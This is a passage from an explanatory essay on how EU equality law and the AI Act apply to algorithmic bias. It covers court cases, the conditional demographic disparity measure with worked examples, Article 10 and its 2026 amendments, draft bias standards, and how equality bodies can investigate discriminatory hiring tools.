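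The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but explained how to reach it. If the company had chosen the district for reasons related to its residents' ethnicity, this was direct discrimination. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, even if the disadvantage was not especially serious. The company would then have to show that it had no less harmful way to stop the tampering. Nobody in *CHEZ* needed an impact ratio, because the meters and the district's ethnic make-up were obvious. A lender whose software demands larger deposits in one postcode could face the same questions, even if ethnicity is on its blocklist.

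Under *Test-Achats* (2011), an accurate prediction is not always a defence. An EU directive let insurers charge women and men different premiums if reliable data showed that sex was a decisive factor in the risk. The Court struck down that exception from December 2012, because it had no end date and conflicted with the directive's aim of equal premiums. If women have fewer car accidents than otherwise similar men, an insurer's prices will now be badly calibrated by sex. The European Commission's guidance still allowed insurers to use factors that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, if they are risk factors in their own right. Whether a factor meets that condition depends on why it predicts claims, which a correlation with sex can't show.

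### Why the legal test resists automation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, call the European approach "contextual equality". Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what counts as a disadvantage and how large a gap is acceptable. The acceptable gap can depend on the type of harm, whether it falls on a minority, and the history of injustice in the country concerned. A developer who automates a fairness test has to settle these questions in advance, and so takes over choices that the law gives to judges.

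They also argue that people rarely get from software the signals that often lead them to suspect discrimination and bring a case, such as a manager's remark or a rule that looks unfair, as the meters did. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a bank whose website refuses a loan without showing the customer why. Software can also disadvantage a group that doesn't match any protected characteristic, and its members may not know they belong to that group.

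Wachter and colleagues therefore want courts to use statistics more. Their title is stronger than their conclusion, because they think organisations can measure a disparity automatically and leave judges to decide what it means. That division seems right, but choosing what to measure already involves some of the judgement they want to reserve for courts.

### Conditional demographic disparity

The measure that Wachter and colleagues propose is conditional demographic disparity. A demographic disparity exists if a group makes up a larger share of the rejected than of the accepted. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way. In this invented example, an employer receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

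| Applicants who want | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's share of the accepted | Women's share of the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | 400 of 800 | 200 of 400 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Part-time work | 40 of 200 | 120 of 600 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Either | 440 of 1,000 | 320 of 1,000 | 42.1% | 54.8% |

Overall, women's share of the rejected is 12.7 percentage points higher than their share of the accepted. Among people who want the same hours, the two shares are equal.

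Suppose instead that the employer accepted 420 men and 180 women for full-time work. Women would then be 30% of the accepted and 36.7% of the rejected in that row, a disparity of 6.7 points. One way to summarise the table is to average the rows by their number of applicants:

(1,200 ÷ 2,000) × 6.7 + (800 ÷ 2,000) × 0 = 4.0 points

Preferring full-time staff is a classic example of indirect sex discrimination, even if the employer otherwise treats women and men alike, as the one in the original table could argue it does. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a German department store made it harder for part-time staff to get a company pension. The Court of Justice held that this was unlawful if it affected far more women than men, unless the store could justify it objectively. If an employer tests for bias by comparing only women and men who work the same hours, the test leaves out the disparity that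 the employer should have to justify.

If the two rows were two different jobs, conditioning would make much more sense. One job might have more applicants per place, and comparing people who applied for the same job avoids the error in the pooled audit of two employers in New York. The numbers would be identical, so an auditor cannot tell from the calculation which of the two situations applies.

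Choosing a condition treats differences based on it as acceptable, at least for the test. An employer should therefore publish the disparity with and without each condition, and separately explain why it chose that condition. Otherwise, it could keep adding conditions until the disparity disappeared.

Like Meta's variance measure, conditional demographic disparity makes disparities look small when the group is small. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the employer accepts 5 of them and 490 of the other 980. The minority makes up 1% of accepted applicants and 3% of rejected applicants, so the measured gap is only two points, even though minority applicants were half as likely as the others to be accepted.

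### The case for firm thresholds

Even defenders of flexibility acknowledge its drawbacks. Wachter and colleagues warn that it can favour would-be discriminators, who can choose the metrics that suit them. Meding calls this "fairness hacking". Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that open-ended standards are often hard to apply, because whether a justification succeeds depends on all the circumstances.

A firm threshold would make it harder to pick whichever metric gives a favorable result, as long as the law also specified the metric. Employers would know in advance when they had a problem, and an investigator with hundreds of complaints could decide where to start. People in different countries would be more likely to get the same protection.

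Critics usually object that a single cutoff suits neither small nor large groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes replacing it with a statistical test that adapts to group size. The test would also report the smallest disparity the data could reveal, so an auditor would not mistake a shortage of data for an absence of disparity. This is an improvement, but somebody still has to choose the significance level, which is another fixed number.

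A threshold would be easier to defend if crossing it only required the organisation to explain itself. EU law already shifts the burden of proof when the facts suggest discrimination, and crossing a threshold could be one way to trigger that shift. Judges would still decide whether the explanation was good enough, and could hear cases below the threshold. Zuiderveen Borgesius prefers rules for particular sectors to general ones, and thresholds also seem more workable when set by sector, since a gap that is tolerable in advertising might not be in welfare investigations.

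### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act classifies systems as "high-risk" if they serve certain purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. It gives most duties to the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, and fewer to the deployer that uses it. Amsterdam was effectively both, whereas an employer that buys a CV-scoring tool is only a deployer.

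Article 10 governs the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

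The Act calls for particular attention to bias where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police who record more crime where they patrol more. Software that learns from these records then sends even more police there.

Article 10 of the AI Act doesn't specify a fairness metric, and Meding notes that the Act doesn't define "bias" either. The omission makes sense because the article refers to discrimination that other EU laws prohibit, and those laws set no numerical threshold. A metric in the AI Act would have changed what counts as discrimination, or at least competed with the courts' approach. It would also have had to suit both job applications and police work. According to *Standardised bias?*, a paper in Internet Policy Review, the Act sets out principles and leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies.

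A provider's compliance with Article 10 does not show that users of its system comply with equality law. Suppose a provider trains a CV-scoring tool on representative data, finds no serious bias and documents its work properly. An employer then interviews only the top-scoring 5% of applicants, which excludes nearly everyone over 50. A court would ask whether the employer's rule disadvantaged older applicants and whether the employer could justify it. The provider's good data might help with the justification but would not settle either question.

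The reverse is also possible. A vendor that never examines its data can breach Article 10 even if its tool discriminates against nobody.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European data protection law generally forbids organisations from using "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not among them, so Amsterdam could test for disparities by those characteristics without an exception. Testing by ethnicity is much harder because it needs an exception. Estimating ethnicity from surnames, as US lenders do, probably wouldn't avoid the problem, since the estimate is sensitive too.

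The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this exception into a new Article 4a. It now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer may therefore use such data to test a tool it has bought.

Six conditions apply:

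- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the task.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
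- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the requirement that such use be strictly necessary. The final text keeps that requirement.

These conditions protect people whose data could be misused, but two of them make good testing harder. If no other party may see the data, an outside auditor may have to ask the organisation to run the tests itself, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam. Early deletion makes it harder to detect disparities that return after a correction. The disparities in Smart Check changed direction between the test on old applications and the live pilot. An organisation that had deleted its data after the first correction would have had to collect it again to notice the change.

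Article 4a only permits this testing. It expressly creates no duty for organisations outside Article 10 to look for bias, so an employer that does not want to find bias can still decline to collect the data.

### The later dates and the draft standard

The exception already applies, but the duty it supports does not yet. Article 10 was due to apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, the Commission had proposed to start the rules some months after the standards became available, and no later than those two dates. The final law fixes the start at those dates.

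The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A vendor that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to comply with Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The easiest way for providers to comply with the AI Act is to follow standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers, but they do not presume that the provider complies with equality law.

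The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. The German standards body's project entry, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dates the draft to November 2026 and says it will define concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up work on AI standards by skipping the final vote if an earlier consultation is favourable. They would then leave comments from that consultation for the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, objections to its choice of measures might not change the text that providers first use.

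The draft's scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. That is a sensible way to define a product defect but a poor guide to discrimination, because a company may want the arrangement that discriminates, as the Bulgarian electricity company did when it placed its meters. Mittelstadt (2024) explains in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* that manufacturers also play a central part in writing standards, while civil society groups often attend only as observers.

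### Which biases in the data matter most

Until there is a standard, providers have to decide for themselves which biases to look for. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested three candidates on seven datasets, covering subjects such as income, credit, reoffending and medical images. They damaged the training data in controlled ways:

- **Underrepresentation:** they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records.
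- **Label bias:** they took members of that group with a good recorded outcome and changed some of those outcomes to bad ones.
- **Proxies:** they added a feature that revealed group membership, or removed the features that revealed it best. They measured the strength of the proxies by how well a separate model could predict the group from all the features together.

They trained each model ten times and tested it on data they had not damaged. A test set with the same false labels would have hidden the harm.

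Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Label bias did more harm, and label bias combined with proxies could be especially serious. An example suggests why. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are all equally qualified, but the records wrongly mark 40 of the women as unqualified. A model with no information about sex learns that everyone has an 80% chance of being qualified, because 160 of the 200 people are recorded as qualified. If other features act as proxies for sex, the model can learn 100% for men and 60% for women. With a cutoff of 70%, the first model accepts everyone and the second rejects every woman.

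This is a reason to be careful with Article 10's demand for representative data. A provider could respond by collecting more records about women, but if the same managers wrote those records, it would mostly be collecting more false labels. Representation still matters when a group's outcomes follow a different pattern, which a model can't learn without examples. The experiments also treated the original labels as correct, although some were already doubtful. The reoffending data came from COMPAS and has the problems of using arrests to measure crime.

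Ceccon and colleagues combined their measures of the three biases into a "data bias profile", which a provider could attach to a dataset. They call it a proof of concept, and in a case study it helped predict which datasets would produce discriminatory models. The profile needs no information from outside the dataset, which makes it convenient but limits what a provider can learn from it about labels, since exposing the bias in the hospital's cost data required separate records of illness.

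### What an investigator can demand

Most EU countries have at least one equality body, a public institution that helps victims of discrimination and may investigate complaints. Mittelstadt wrote a guide for these bodies on using the AI Act. He argues that the Act relies mainly on self-assessment by providers for oversight, so it is important that somebody else reads the results.

Suppose a woman complains in 2028 that a hiring tool rejected her because of her sex. If her government has named the equality body as one of the authorities with powers under Article 77, the investigator can take these steps:

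1. Ask for the documents that the Act requires. For a high-risk system, these include a description of the data, the provider's test results, the metrics it used for potentially discriminatory effects, and its plans for managing risks and monitoring the system after sale.
2. Ask for the fundamental rights impact assessment, if the employer had to write one. Public bodies generally do, but most private employers don't.
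3. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone broke the law, ask for a technical test of the system.

When Mittelstadt wrote the guide, equality bodies were to have direct access to the documents. Since the 2026 changes, they have to ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act. The authority must get the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary and hand them over without undue delay. This adds a step, though it may help a small equality body that a large vendor would otherwise ignore. Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question organisations directly.

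The investigator might learn from the documents that the vendor never compared the tool's results for women and men, trained it on managers' ratings, or knew of a disparity and sold the tool anyway. Any of these findings would be a useful lead, and the last could be strong evidence.

They would probably not prove the woman's case. The vendor's tests, like New York's pooled audits, may not reflect this employer's applicants or cutoff. Mittelstadt lists unclear thresholds and missing data among the problems that equality bodies still face. If the vendor reports that the tool recommends 45% of women and 50% of men, the investigator has no number in EU law to compare those rates with. The vendor's documents also cannot justify this employer's use of the tool.

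The investigator would therefore also need the employer's records of who applied for the job, how the tool scored them, whom the recruiters rejected and why. An employer that never recorded its recruiters' reasons may be unable to provide them.
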